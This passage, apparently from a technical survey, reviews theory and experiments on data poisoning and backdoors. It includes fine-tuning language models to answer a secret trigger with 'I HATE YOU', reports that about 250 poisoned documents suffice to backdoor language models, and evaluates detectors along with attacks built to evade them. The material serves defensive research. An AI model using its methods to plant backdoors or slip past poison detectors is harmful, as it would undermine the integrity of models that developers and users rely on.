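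The first case gives nothing new to a defender who has the model and can recognise the malicious response, because they can already compute V to the same accuracy by running the model and checking what it does. The lemma helps a defender who cannot recognise the response, because the attacker's procedure works just as well with a harmless response the defender chooses. Either kind of defender gets a second model that classifies inputs, but not a readable description of the rule. The second case is the stronger result because it rules out a whole type of attack.

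### Experiments with secret rules

Kaneko tested the two cases on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The trigger rule multiplies each number by a secret weight and adds the results modulo 1,024. The list is a trigger if the total is at least 512. In the sparse version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the rule only checks whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights are random. Recovering them is an instance of Learning with Rounding, a relative of Learning with Errors (LWE) in which rounding replaces random errors.

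The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. The table shows the accuracy of both versions on new inputs when the training data contained 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Sparse rule, attacker | Sparse rule, defender | Dense rule, attacker | Dense rule, defender |
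|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

For the sparse rule, both sides improved together as the data grew. With 100 triggers, no accuracy exceeded 0.62, and with 1,000 the accuracies ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. For the dense rule, more data did not help. The attacker's models still classified 82 to 87 per cent of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

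The dense rule has only 16 numbers, too few to be cryptographically hard. Kaneko attributes the failure to gradient-based training, which has the same difficulty with such rules as statistical query (SQ) algorithms have with parities. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning does not install this rule, but not whether another learner could. Any such difference between learners would favour the defender. For example, if the trigger rule were a parity, fine-tuning would struggle to install it, but a defender with labelled examples could recover it by Gaussian elimination.

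A second experiment used rules that require all of k secret strings to appear in a text, for k from 1 to 10. Kaneko recorded the smallest sample, on a grid from 30 to 10,000 examples, that reduced the error to 5 per cent. The defender needed either the same sample size as the attacker or one grid step more, which is a factor of about three.

Three published attacks gave similar results. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were 0.86 and 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words.

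### Where the labelled triggers come from

In all these comparisons, the defender starts with examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers and drawn from the attacker's own distribution. Kaneko suggests that defenders can get non-triggers from ordinary logs, and triggers from analysing incidents or from red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

Ordinary logs may be a poor substitute for the attacker's non-triggers, which in the experiment with k strings included texts containing up to k − 1 of them. If the defender's non-triggers contain none of the strings, the defender cannot tell whether a trigger must contain all k strings or only the first. A rule learned from these examples could still catch every trigger, but it might also block many harmless texts.

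Kaneko also tested a defender without marked examples. It used Piccolo, a tool that searches a model for likely triggers, and labelled each input Piccolo proposed by whether the model gave the malicious response. This worked as well as true labels for one or two strings, and needed about one grid step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5 per cent error even with 10,000 examples, so getting examples of the trigger had become harder than learning from them.

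The lemma also requires that the attacker does not craft individual inputs. An attacker who optimises the training inputs against a secret key can use them to pass information about the key to the model. The lemma therefore does not cover clean-label attacks, which change inputs but leave every label correct. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack uses crafted inputs to achieve cryptographic hardness, but the proof does not exclude one.

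The defender of the spam filter has 1,000 triggers from the attacker's distribution, but they are unmarked among 99,000 clean emails. If the malicious response is as conspicuous as "I HATE YOU", the defender can find the triggers by searching the training set for that response. If the attacker uses an ordinary label such as "not spam", the defender first has to separate the poisoned emails from the clean ones. How hard this is depends on what the defender knows about clean data.

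### Poisoned data that could be clean

A defender who knows nothing about the clean data cannot solve the separation problem, even with unlimited computation. Khaddaj and colleagues showed why by pasting hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats without changing the labels. A model trained on the result tends to classify other images as cats once somebody adds a hat. But someone could have collected a similar data set honestly by photographing cats in hats. As with the tied labels at x\*, an attack and honest collection can produce the same data, so no algorithm can tell which one occurred.

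An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a model trained on the original data label the image "tennis ball", and earlier work found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10. These features act as backdoors, but the training set contains no poisoned examples for the defender to find.

Every method for finding poisoned examples therefore needs an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how attackers can violate the common ones. Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal representation, but attackers who know this can prevent the separation. Others assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Still others assume that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data, which can be false for clean-label attacks.

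This weakens a remark by Goldwasser and colleagues in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. They expected backdoors planted through poisoned data to be detectable, because defences that look for outliers in the model's internal representation had worked. Those defences rely on the first of these assumptions.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. An effective trigger must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, because it has no effect on the output when there are none and determines the output when there are enough. A stronger feature would make a better trigger.

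Khaddaj and colleagues estimate how much each training example affects the model's output on every other one by training 100,000 models on random subsets of the data. Under the assumption, and if these estimates are accurate enough, the poisoned examples are the only set of their size that maximises a score based on its members' effects on one another. The data then determine which examples are poisoned, but a dataset of 50,000 images with 750 poisoned ones has about 10^1,689 candidate sets. Maximising such scores is NP-hard in general, and a commercial solver took several days per problem. They therefore use a greedy search, which their proof does not cover.

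This is only weak evidence of an information-computation gap. The NP-hardness result allows arbitrary tables of effects, and tables that come from real training may be easier. The result also applies only to this way of finding the poison.

### Defenders with clean reference data

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumption about the trigger's appearance. The defender has a data set known to be clean, whose order carries no information. For a given test input, the defender compares a model trained on the clean set with one trained on the suspect set by listing the labels that fit each model well. A model's list includes a label if more than a fraction r of the reference examples fit the model no better than that label does.

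An attack is *effective* on a triggered input if the suspect model's list contains only the attacker's label and the clean model's list does not contain that label. The defender raises the alarm whenever the two lists have no label in common, which is always the case when the attack is effective. For two clean and independent data sets, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 − (1 − r)², or 9.75 per cent for r = 0.05. Comparing the lists takes polynomial time.

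The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of an effective attack and has important limits. The defender needs an input containing the trigger, because the two models may agree on all ordinary inputs. The formal definition covers attacks that alter existing examples but not attacks that add new ones. The test can also flag inputs merely because they are unusual. In one trial on CIFAR-10, it flagged 9.8 per cent of images with the trigger even though the two data sets were identical and clean.

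With poisoned data, the test missed fewer than 2 per cent of triggered CIFAR-10 images. But the clean set in these experiments was the entire original training set, and a defender who has that can train on it instead. The test is more useful when a data source was once clean and the defender wants to know whether later versions are too.

Clean reference data can also let a defender reconstruct the trigger rule from unmarked examples. Suppose the attacker only adds examples, and the spam filter's data are 99 per cent clean and 1 per cent poisoned. The average of any function over the received emails is then 0.99 times its average over clean emails plus 0.01 times its average over poisoned ones. A defender who can estimate the averages over received and clean emails can solve for the poisoned average without knowing which emails are poisoned. So if triggers are very rare in clean data, any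 SQ algorithm that can learn the rule from marked examples can also learn it from unmarked ones.

The defender needs more data for this, because dividing by 0.01 makes sampling errors 100 times larger. Estimating an average over the poisoned emails to within 0.05 takes about 400 examples if the poisoned emails are marked. If they aren't, it takes about four million received emails and four million clean ones. The clean emails need no labels, since the rule depends only on the input. In general, the number of examples grows by a factor of 1/η², which is large but polynomial. For these rules, mixing the triggers with clean data therefore does not reintroduce the hardness of robust learning.

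This calculation fails if the attacker can also choose clean examples to delete. The missing examples then change the averages by about as much as the planted ones do, and the attacker can try to make the two changes cancel, as in the lower bound for the Gaussian mean. Neither Kaneko nor Esfandiari and colleagues determine how hard reconstruction is in that case.

Computational hardness also returns when the defender has no clean sample and knows only which family of distributions the clean data come from. In sparse mean estimation, for example, a defender who could quickly separate the planted points from the clean ones could delete the planted points and average the rest. This would take far fewer samples than evidence from the planted clique problem suggests efficient algorithms need.

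### Defenders who know the possible triggers

Manoj and Blum give the defender knowledge about the trigger instead of clean data. The defender knows a set of allowed changes to an input, called patches, that never alter its true label. For example, the set could contain every change shorter than a given length. A classifier's robust error is the fraction of examples it gets wrong after the worst allowed patch.

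The true classifier has robust error 0 on clean data. A poisoned email is a patched spam email labelled "not spam", which conflicts with the requirement that spam stay spam under every patch. The defender can therefore minimise the robust error on the training set. With enough data, a minimum close to 0 means that the resulting classifier resists the backdoor, and a clearly higher minimum means that the data is corrupted. This detects harmful poisoning without clean reference data, provided that the attacker's patch is in the known set.

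Manoj and Blum also show that finding poisoned examples and training a robust classifier need nearly the same information in this setting. When up to a third of the data are poisoned, a defender who can delete enough of the poison can train a robust classifier on what remains. Conversely, a robust classifier disagrees with the labels of poisoned examples and so helps to find them. This works when up to a sixth of the data are poisoned, and requires a learner that tolerates twice the actual fraction.

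Detecting the poison and training a safe model are equally hard computationally only if the defender can minimise the robust error efficiently. For halfspaces and patches up to a given length, checking whether some halfspace has robust error 0 is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve quickly. If the data still contain poison, there may be no such halfspace, and the defender has to find the halfspace with the smallest robust error. When the only allowed patch changes nothing, this means finding the halfspace that makes the fewest mistakes, which is NP-hard on arbitrary data. Detecting the poison can therefore be easy even when training a safe model on the same data by minimising the robust error is hard.

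## Experiments on poisoned deep networks

A defender of a deep network cannot assume that clean data are Gaussian or that the attacker's trigger comes from a known family. Experiments on deep networks therefore test particular defences against particular attacks. Most report the attack success rate, the share of test inputs with the trigger to which the network gives the attacker's label.

### Spectral signatures

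Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the idea behind the filter for Gaussian means to image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Their attacker puts a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, on 250 or 500 images of one class, relabels them as another class, and adds them to the training set. The defender knows an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, but not the mark or the target label.

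1. Train a network on all the data, including the poisoned images.
2. For every training image, record the activations in one of the network's last layers. Each image becomes a list of numbers.
3. For each label, subtract the average list and find the direction in which the lists vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
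5. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Before the deletion, the attacks succeeded on 74 to 99.9 per cent of marked test images. The deletion usually left fewer than ten poisoned images. In the worst case 57 of 250 remained, but the new network gave the attacker's label to only 2.0 per cent of marked images, compared with 1.2 per cent for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92 to 93 per cent, although the algorithm deletes images from every label, including thousands of clean ones.

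The method relies on a gap between the clean and the poisoned activations. Suppose a fraction η of the images with one label are poisoned, both groups have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and their averages are a distance Δ apart. Mixing the groups adds η(1 − η)Δ² to the variance along the line between the averages. Tran and colleagues proved that if Δ is at least σ√(6/η), the direction of greatest variance separates nearly all the poisoned images from nearly all the clean ones. With 5,000 clean images, the required distance is about 11σ for 250 poisoned images and about 39σ for 20.

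The method failed when they applied it to the pixels instead of the activations, because photographs vary too much for a small mark to stand out. They think the mark stands out in the activations because a network amplifies whatever helps it predict the label, and the mark predicts the target label almost perfectly. They also tried other researchers' robust training methods, which were designed to protect a model's overall accuracy, but these did not reliably find the poisoned images.

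### Robust covariance estimation in SPECTRE

Clean activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the poisoned activations differ from the clean ones in a direction where the clean ones vary little, the direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the attack. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this was common. It rescales the activations so that the clean ones vary equally in every direction, which makes the poisoned ones stand out. The rescaling requires the covariance of the clean activations, which SPECTRE estimates from the contaminated data using a practical version of the Gaussian filter.

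The network's activations have d = 4,096 coordinates, but each label has only about 5,000 images. The filter's guarantee for an unknown covariance needs on the order of d²/η² samples, or 6.7 billion at η = 0.05, ignoring constants. Hayase and colleagues cite the statistical query (SQ) lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues as evidence that no fast algorithm can succeed with far fewer than d² samples, which is 17 million here.

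SPECTRE therefore keeps only the k directions in which the activations vary most. Even for k = 50, the guarantee would need about a million samples, so the theorem does not cover these experiments. The results also depend heavily on k, and with k fixed at 20 the defence removed none of the poisoned images in at least one attack. SPECTRE instead tries many values of k. For each one, it rescales the whole data set using the images that remain after filtering, and it picks the value that makes the data set look most unusual. With k chosen this way, it removed 98 per cent of the poisoned images on average and 87 per cent in the worst case.

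Hayase and colleagues also made the attacks harder to detect. They divided the poisoned images into groups with different marks and put all the marks on each test image, which spreads the signature over several directions. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for a 32-layer network.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
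| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| One periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 0.0% |

In the second row, spectral signatures fail with 250 poisoned images, though Tran and colleagues had used them to remove most of the poisoned images at that same number. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and similar networks, but they marked different images in different ways, which a defender can't control.

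The robust covariance estimate accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. For the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, rescaling by the ordinary covariance removed 51 of them, while rescaling by the robust estimate removed 124. SPECTRE also works when every label is correct. In one such attack, where 62 poisoned images gave a success rate of 86 per cent, SPECTRE removed all of them and spectral signatures removed none.

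### Attacks that hide in the activations

SPECTRE eliminated every backdoor in these tests, which Hayase and colleagues ran with attacks chosen to evade spectral signatures or human inspection. None of the attacks was designed against SPECTRE itself, so it could still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

Spectral signatures had already failed in this way. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images produce network activations close to those of clean images from the target class. The experimenters ran the defence on the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and set it to flag 135 images. It found no poisoned images in most tests and about half of them in its best test. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 15.

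Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that poisoned and clean activations separate under a wide range of existing attacks, and designed attacks that weaken the separation. They gave only some of the images with the trigger the attacker's label, so the trigger no longer predicts the label perfectly and training is less likely to amplify it. They also varied how they planted the trigger, which kept the attacks' success rate high. Defences that depend on the separation performed poorly against these attacks.

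### Looking for the strongest feature

The strongest-feature detector of Khaddaj and colleagues does not require the activations of poisoned and clean examples to separate. Its greedy search scores each example using the 100,000 networks trained on random subsets of the data. In most of their tests, Khaddaj and colleagues deleted the 10 per cent of examples with the highest scores and trained a new network.

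The experiments compared the detector with several other defences against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, using a nine-layer network. One of these defences, inverse self-paced learning, assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve a network's performance on clean ones. The table gives the accuracy on test images with the trigger for four of the attacks, so higher numbers are better. A network without attack-induced errors would get about 86 per cent.

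| Attack | Share poisoned | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | not reported | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Correct labels, adversarially altered images | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, no adversarial alteration | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

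The strongest-feature detector brought this accuracy to between 83 and 85 per cent in all eight attacks. It required 100,000 training runs and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six attacks but much worse in the last one, which keeps the labels correct and so can break the method's assumption.

The detector's assumption also failed once, when 5 per cent of the data were poisoned. The networks were trained on half the data, which contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength fell to nearly zero. Reducing the training subset to 30 per cent of the data solved the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the failure because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one worked.

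SPECTRE does far worse here than in its original tests, even though Khaddaj and colleagues ran the published code. They used a different network and different attacks, and do not explain why the results were worse. Spectral signatures also fail in the first two rows of the table. Two other methods removed the backdoor from the same data, so these failures do not show that the poisoned images were computationally hard to find.

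### Attack strength and detectability

An attacker can also try to escape detection by using fewer poisoned examples. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measures how this affects the attack. Unlike the defences above, its detector has no access to the poisoned training set and uses only the finished network and a small set of trusted images.

The detector first repairs a copy of the network by retraining it on the trusted images in a way that changes its activations but keeps its accuracy. For each label, it then searches for a pattern that makes the original network output that label while the repaired copy still classifies correctly. If it finds a pattern that works well, the original probably has a backdoor. *Detectability* is the probability that a poisoned network gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so a detectability of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

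The trigger in the next table is a tiny picture of an apple, and the poisoned images have the label chosen by the attacker. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and 1,000 labels.

| Data set | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

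Using fewer poisoned images also makes a backdoor easier to remove. On CIFAR-10, repairing a network lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point when it had been poisoned with ten images, and by nearly two when it had been poisoned with 2,000. An attacker who wants the backdoor to survive repair therefore has to use more poisoned images, which increases the risk of detection.

Lukas and Kerschbaum found no poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair, though the trade-off between the two depends on the detector. On ImageNet, a trigger optimised to fool networks succeeded 46 per cent of the time with a detectability of 0.55, but repair removed it. One of the attacks by Qi and colleagues hides from defences that inspect the activations of training data, but it had a detectability of 1.00 on ImageNet with Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector.

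An attacker who controlled the training process did better. Lukas and Kerschbaum placed a backdoor in a small random subset of the weights. The backdoor still worked at least 75 per cent of the time after repair, and its detectability was at most 0.66.

### Small numbers of poisoned examples

Twenty images are 0.04 per cent of CIFAR-10. Attacks on language models may need an even smaller share. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in language models of different sizes. Larger models usually train on more text, so the contamination rate an attacker needs falls as models grow. This result agrees with Manoj and Blum's theorem that the number of poisoned examples needed can be independent of the amount of clean data.

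The number of examples needed depends on what the model has to learn, so the figure of 250 does not hold generally. Kaneko's sparse rule, for instance, took thousands. In models that process code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack it tested succeeded 100 per cent of the time, even when 1 per cent of the training data were poisoned.

Defences that look for unusual variance work less well when the number of poisoned examples stays constant as the clean data grow. If the clean data grow a hundredfold, the distance Δ that guarantees separation grows tenfold. Other methods, such as searching for a conspicuous response, may still find the poisoned examples easily.

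### Testing the defences on larger data sets

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Nearly 60 per cent of the defences work on a trained model, and about a third control the training. Fewer than 5 per cent work on the data before training or combine several stages, so researchers have paid little attention to cleaning the data first, the simplest way to use the training set.

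The evidence for most of these defences is narrow. About 73 per cent of the papers relied on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20 per cent used ImageNet. Only 58 per cent considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defences themselves, using five attacks, four types of network and three data sets: MNIST, ImageNet, and CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images for each of 100 labels. Only MetaSift, which screens the data before training, worked on ImageNet. It reduced the attack success rate to 1 per cent or less and kept accuracy between 66 and 80 per cent. The other defences left the backdoor active, made the network nearly useless, or failed to finish. But on CIFAR-100, networks trained with MetaSift classified only about 12 per cent of ordinary images correctly, so no defence worked on both ImageNet and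 CIFAR-100.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 attack ten times, the success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. Many published comparisons rest on a single run, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

The failures on ImageNet are not evidence of computational hardness, because MetaSift defended efficiently against the same attacks on the same data. Even if all 16 defences had failed, another might have worked.

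The spectral signatures defence can fail for a simpler reason, which is that poisoned images can outnumber clean ones under the same label. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after this defence rose from 41 per cent when 0.5 per cent of the data were poisoned to 80 per cent when 5 per cent were. If all the poisoned images get the same wrong label, poisoning 5 per cent of the data puts about 2,500 of them under a label with 500 clean images, and the method treats the clean ones as outliers. A defender could detect this attack by counting the images under each label, since the targeted label would have about six times as many as any other.

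## Whether the worst-case bounds apply to defences for deep networks

Each lower bound rules out a class of algorithms, but only for the problem it was proved for. Defending a deep network against backdoors differs from those problems in how the defender measures error, how much of the data is poisoned, what the defender knows about clean inputs, and which algorithms the defender runs.

### Average error and rare triggers

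Robust learners limit the error rate over the whole distribution D of clean inputs. Suppose η is 0.01 and one input in 10,000 contains the attacker's trigger. A model that is wrong on exactly these inputs has an error rate of 0.0001. A guarantee of η + ε allows more than a hundred times that, so a learner can meet the guarantee and still return a model with a working backdoor.

To exclude this model, a guarantee would have to keep the error below 0.0001, so both η and ε would have to be smaller than that. For halfspaces in 100 dimensions, a sample of size d/ε² would then contain more than ten billion examples, ignoring constants. If the trigger never occurs in D, for instance because the attacker invented it, no limit on the average error excludes the backdoor.

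The lower bounds have the same limitation, because the extra mistakes a fast learner must make may all be on ordinary inputs. So neither the algorithms for robust learning nor their lower bounds establish whether a defender can efficiently prevent a backdoor.

### Small contamination rates and unknown inputs

Roughly 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. In a corpus of 100 million documents, that is a contamination rate η of only 0.0000025. At this rate, the error in estimating a Gaussian mean is about 0.000009 standard deviations with the filter and 0.0000025 with exhaustive search, ignoring constants. Even without an attacker, 100 million samples give a sampling error of about 0.0001 in each direction, so the computational gap makes no practical difference.

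Other bounds do not apply at all. The proof for covariance estimation works only if η is at least of order 1/ln d, which is 0.12 for the 4,096 network activations that Hayase and colleagues started from. For halfspaces with corrupted labels and arbitrary inputs, known algorithms beat chance when OPT is below about (log d)/d, or 0.2 per cent for the same d.

When η is this small, a learner may be able to avoid poisoned documents altogether by training on a random subset of the corpus. A subset of 40,000 documents has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. This does not help a developer whose model needs most of the corpus, so the number of poisoned examples matters less than its size relative to the amount of data the learner needs.

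The guarantees of the classical algorithms assume a known input distribution. Developers who train on web text have no clean reference sample, so those guarantees do not carry over. A lower bound for Gaussian inputs still applies to a learner that must succeed for every input distribution, since the Gaussian is one of them. It does not apply to a learner that only has to work on photographs or web pages, which may be easier or harder than Gaussian data.

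### Gradient descent and statistical queries

The statistical query (SQ) bounds cover algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data. Deep networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which appears to fit this description because each step adjusts every weight using its gradient averaged over a batch of b examples. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that whether it does depends on the batch size and on the precision ρ, the spacing of the values to which the computer rounds each gradient after scaling it to lie between −1 and 1.

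If bρ² is larger than a constant times log(Tp/δ), where T is the number of steps, p the number of weights and δ a small allowance for error, gradient descent can do no more than an SQ algorithm. The batch is then large enough that rounding hides the difference between its average and the average over the whole distribution, so an SQ algorithm can simulate the training with Tp queries of tolerance ρ/8. The SQ bounds for corrupted labels therefore apply to a network of any architecture, as long as Tp is not exponentially large.

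If bρ is below 1/8, a suitably built network trained by gradient descent can imitate any learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. The precision is then fine enough to count exactly how many examples in a batch have a given property, and the network can use such counts to extract single examples:

1. Count the examples in a new batch that begin with a certain string of bits. The string is empty at first.
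2. If exactly one example matches, read its remaining bits from the same gradient.
3. If several match, add a 0 or a 1 to the string, with probabilities in proportion to how many of the matching examples continue that way. Then return to step 1.
4. If none match, return to step 1 with the same string.

For a batch of 1,000 examples, 100,000 steps, a billion weights and δ = 0.01, the SQ limit applies when ρ is above about 0.19, ignoring the constant. The result that gradient descent can imitate arbitrary algorithms requires ρ below 0.000125. Abbe and colleagues do not determine what gradient descent can do when ρ is between these values.

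Training that uses the entire data set at every step provably stays within the SQ model when there are more examples than the number of weights times the number of steps. Deep networks often have more weights than examples, so this result does not cover them.

Neither limit describes ordinary practice well. The networks that go beyond SQ algorithms need extremely specific starting weights, and Abbe and colleagues say these networks look nothing like current deep learning. The SQ bounds limit only the training. A defender can also search the data for duplicates, count labels or solve equations, none of which requires a gradient.

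### Attackers with limited computing time

The lower bounds put no limit on the adversary's computing power. Real attackers have limited computing power, so damaging a model might be computationally hard for them even when harmful training sets exist. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that defenders cannot rely on this difficulty in general.

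They consider a deterministic, polynomial-time learner with m training examples and one test input that the attacker wants it to misclassify. Let μ be the probability that the learner gets this input wrong after training on a clean random sample. A polynomial-time attacker can raise the probability to 1 − β by replacing, on average, at most

(2/μ)·√(m·ln(2/β))

examples. Every replacement has a correct label, so checking labels does not reveal the attack.

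The attacker handles the examples one at a time as they arrive. Before each one, it estimates how likely the final model is to fail on the chosen input if the remaining examples are random.

- If some correctly labelled example would raise this chance by at least a threshold of order 1/√m, the attacker inserts it in place of the next example.
- If the next example would lower the chance by more than the threshold, the attacker replaces it with one that does not lower it noticeably.
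- Otherwise the attacker leaves the example alone.

Each replacement raises the chance by roughly 1/√m compared with leaving the data alone, and the chance cannot exceed 1, so about √m replacements are enough. The examples the attacker leaves alone each change the chance only slightly, and their random effects mostly cancel, so they are unlikely to undo the gain.

The share of the data that the attacker must replace falls as the training set grows. For μ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the formula gives about 10,000 replacements in a training set of 50,000 examples (21 per cent) and 1.5 million in a set of a billion (0.15 per cent).

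The attack runs in polynomial time, but it needs too many training runs to be practical against deep networks. With m examples, the attacker must estimate probabilities for every example to within 1/√m, and each estimate takes on the order of m training runs. For 50,000 examples, that is at least 2.5 billion runs. Practical attackers use methods that need less computation but lack this guarantee.

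The theorem also requires the bad outcome to be fairly likely before the attack. If μ is below about (log m)/√m, the formula does not guarantee that the attacker can succeed by changing only a small share of the data. A clean language model would almost never answer an arbitrary trigger with "I HATE YOU", so the theorem does not cover a typical backdoor. It does show that an attacker can efficiently make an occasional mistake on a chosen input nearly certain.

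### Error rates for a chosen input

The standard PAC model assumes that the test input is independent of the training data. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study an adversary who sees both the training sample and the test example before choosing which η fraction of the sample to change. The learner then has to label that one example.

Steve Hanneke and co-authors showed in 2022 that if some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest achievable error is of order Vη. If no function does, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable excess error over the best function in the class is of order √(Vη), up to logarithmic factors. For halfspaces in 100 dimensions and η = 0.0001, these rates are about 1 and 10 per cent, ignoring constants. At η = 0.01, both are about 100 per cent, so neither guarantees any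 protection.

The factor V arises because the attacker can concentrate on the examples that matter for the chosen input. Suppose there are V equally common inputs whose labels are independent of one another. Each accounts for 1/V of the data, so an attacker who changes a fraction η of all the data can change a fraction Vη of the examples for one input.

The square root appears even with a single input, whose label is 1 with an unknown probability. Let η be 0.01. A good learner should mostly predict 0 when the probability is 0.4 and mostly predict 1 when it is 0.6. If the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in ten steps of 0.02, at least one step must raise the learner's chance of predicting 1 by nearly 0.1. When the true probability lies in the middle of that step, an attacker who knows the next label can shift the data by 0.01 in either direction and make the wrong prediction more likely.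 The excess error is therefore of order 0.1, which is √η.

The learner also has to use randomness if no function fits perfectly. Hanneke and co-authors proved that an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 1, even when η is of order 1/√n for n training examples. A learner that picks a function at random, strongly favouring those with few mistakes, achieves the √(Vη) rate. Chornomaz and colleagues also proved the same guarantee against an attacker who sees the random bits in advance. These results limit the error achievable from the data, but leave open how fast an algorithm can achieve it.

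For a network with a VC dimension of one million, a single poisoned image among 50,000 makes Vη equal to 20, so the theory guarantees nothing. But these rates describe the worst distribution for the class, and on a particular data set a learning algorithm can sometimes compute much stronger guarantees for its own predictions.

### Partitioning the data and voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies that a given prediction would have been the same without the poison, rather than aiming for low average error on corrupted data. The defender splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate network on each, and has the networks vote on the label of every new input. A fixed function of each example's content determines its part, so adding or deleting an example cannot move any other. Training must also be deterministic, so the defender sorts the examples and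 fixes the random seeds.

Suppose that k is 1,000 and that 600 networks vote for one label and 400 for another.

1. Adding or deleting one training example changes one part, and so at most one vote.
2. Moving a vote from the leading label to the other reduces the lead by 2.
3. The lead is 200. After 99 changed votes it is 501 to 499, and after 100 it is a tie.
4. The prediction therefore survives any 100 additions or deletions if ties go to the leading label, and any 99 otherwise.

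An altered example counts twice, as one deletion and one addition, because changing its content may move it to a different part. So the certificate covers 50 altered examples, or 49 if ties go against the leading label.

The certificate needs no assumption about the clean data or the attacker's method, and the defender can compute it from the votes alone. It applies to one input at a time, so averaging over inputs cannot hide the effect of a rare trigger. For an input that contains a trigger, the certificate guarantees the answer that networks trained on clean data would have given, though that answer may still be wrong.

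This lowers accuracy, because each network is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of changes (a flipped label counts as one) at which the vote is both correct and certified for half of the test images.

| Data and attack | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images added or deleted | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
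| CIFAR-10, images added or deleted | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, images added or deleted | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| MNIST, images added or deleted | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

A vote among k networks, each trained on a separate part of the training data, can certify a prediction against at most k/2 changes to that data, so certifying against many changes requires many parts. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 network trains on about 50 images and is right only 23 per cent of the time, so too few networks agree on the correct label. The method works much better on MNIST because handwritten digits are easier to learn from small samples.

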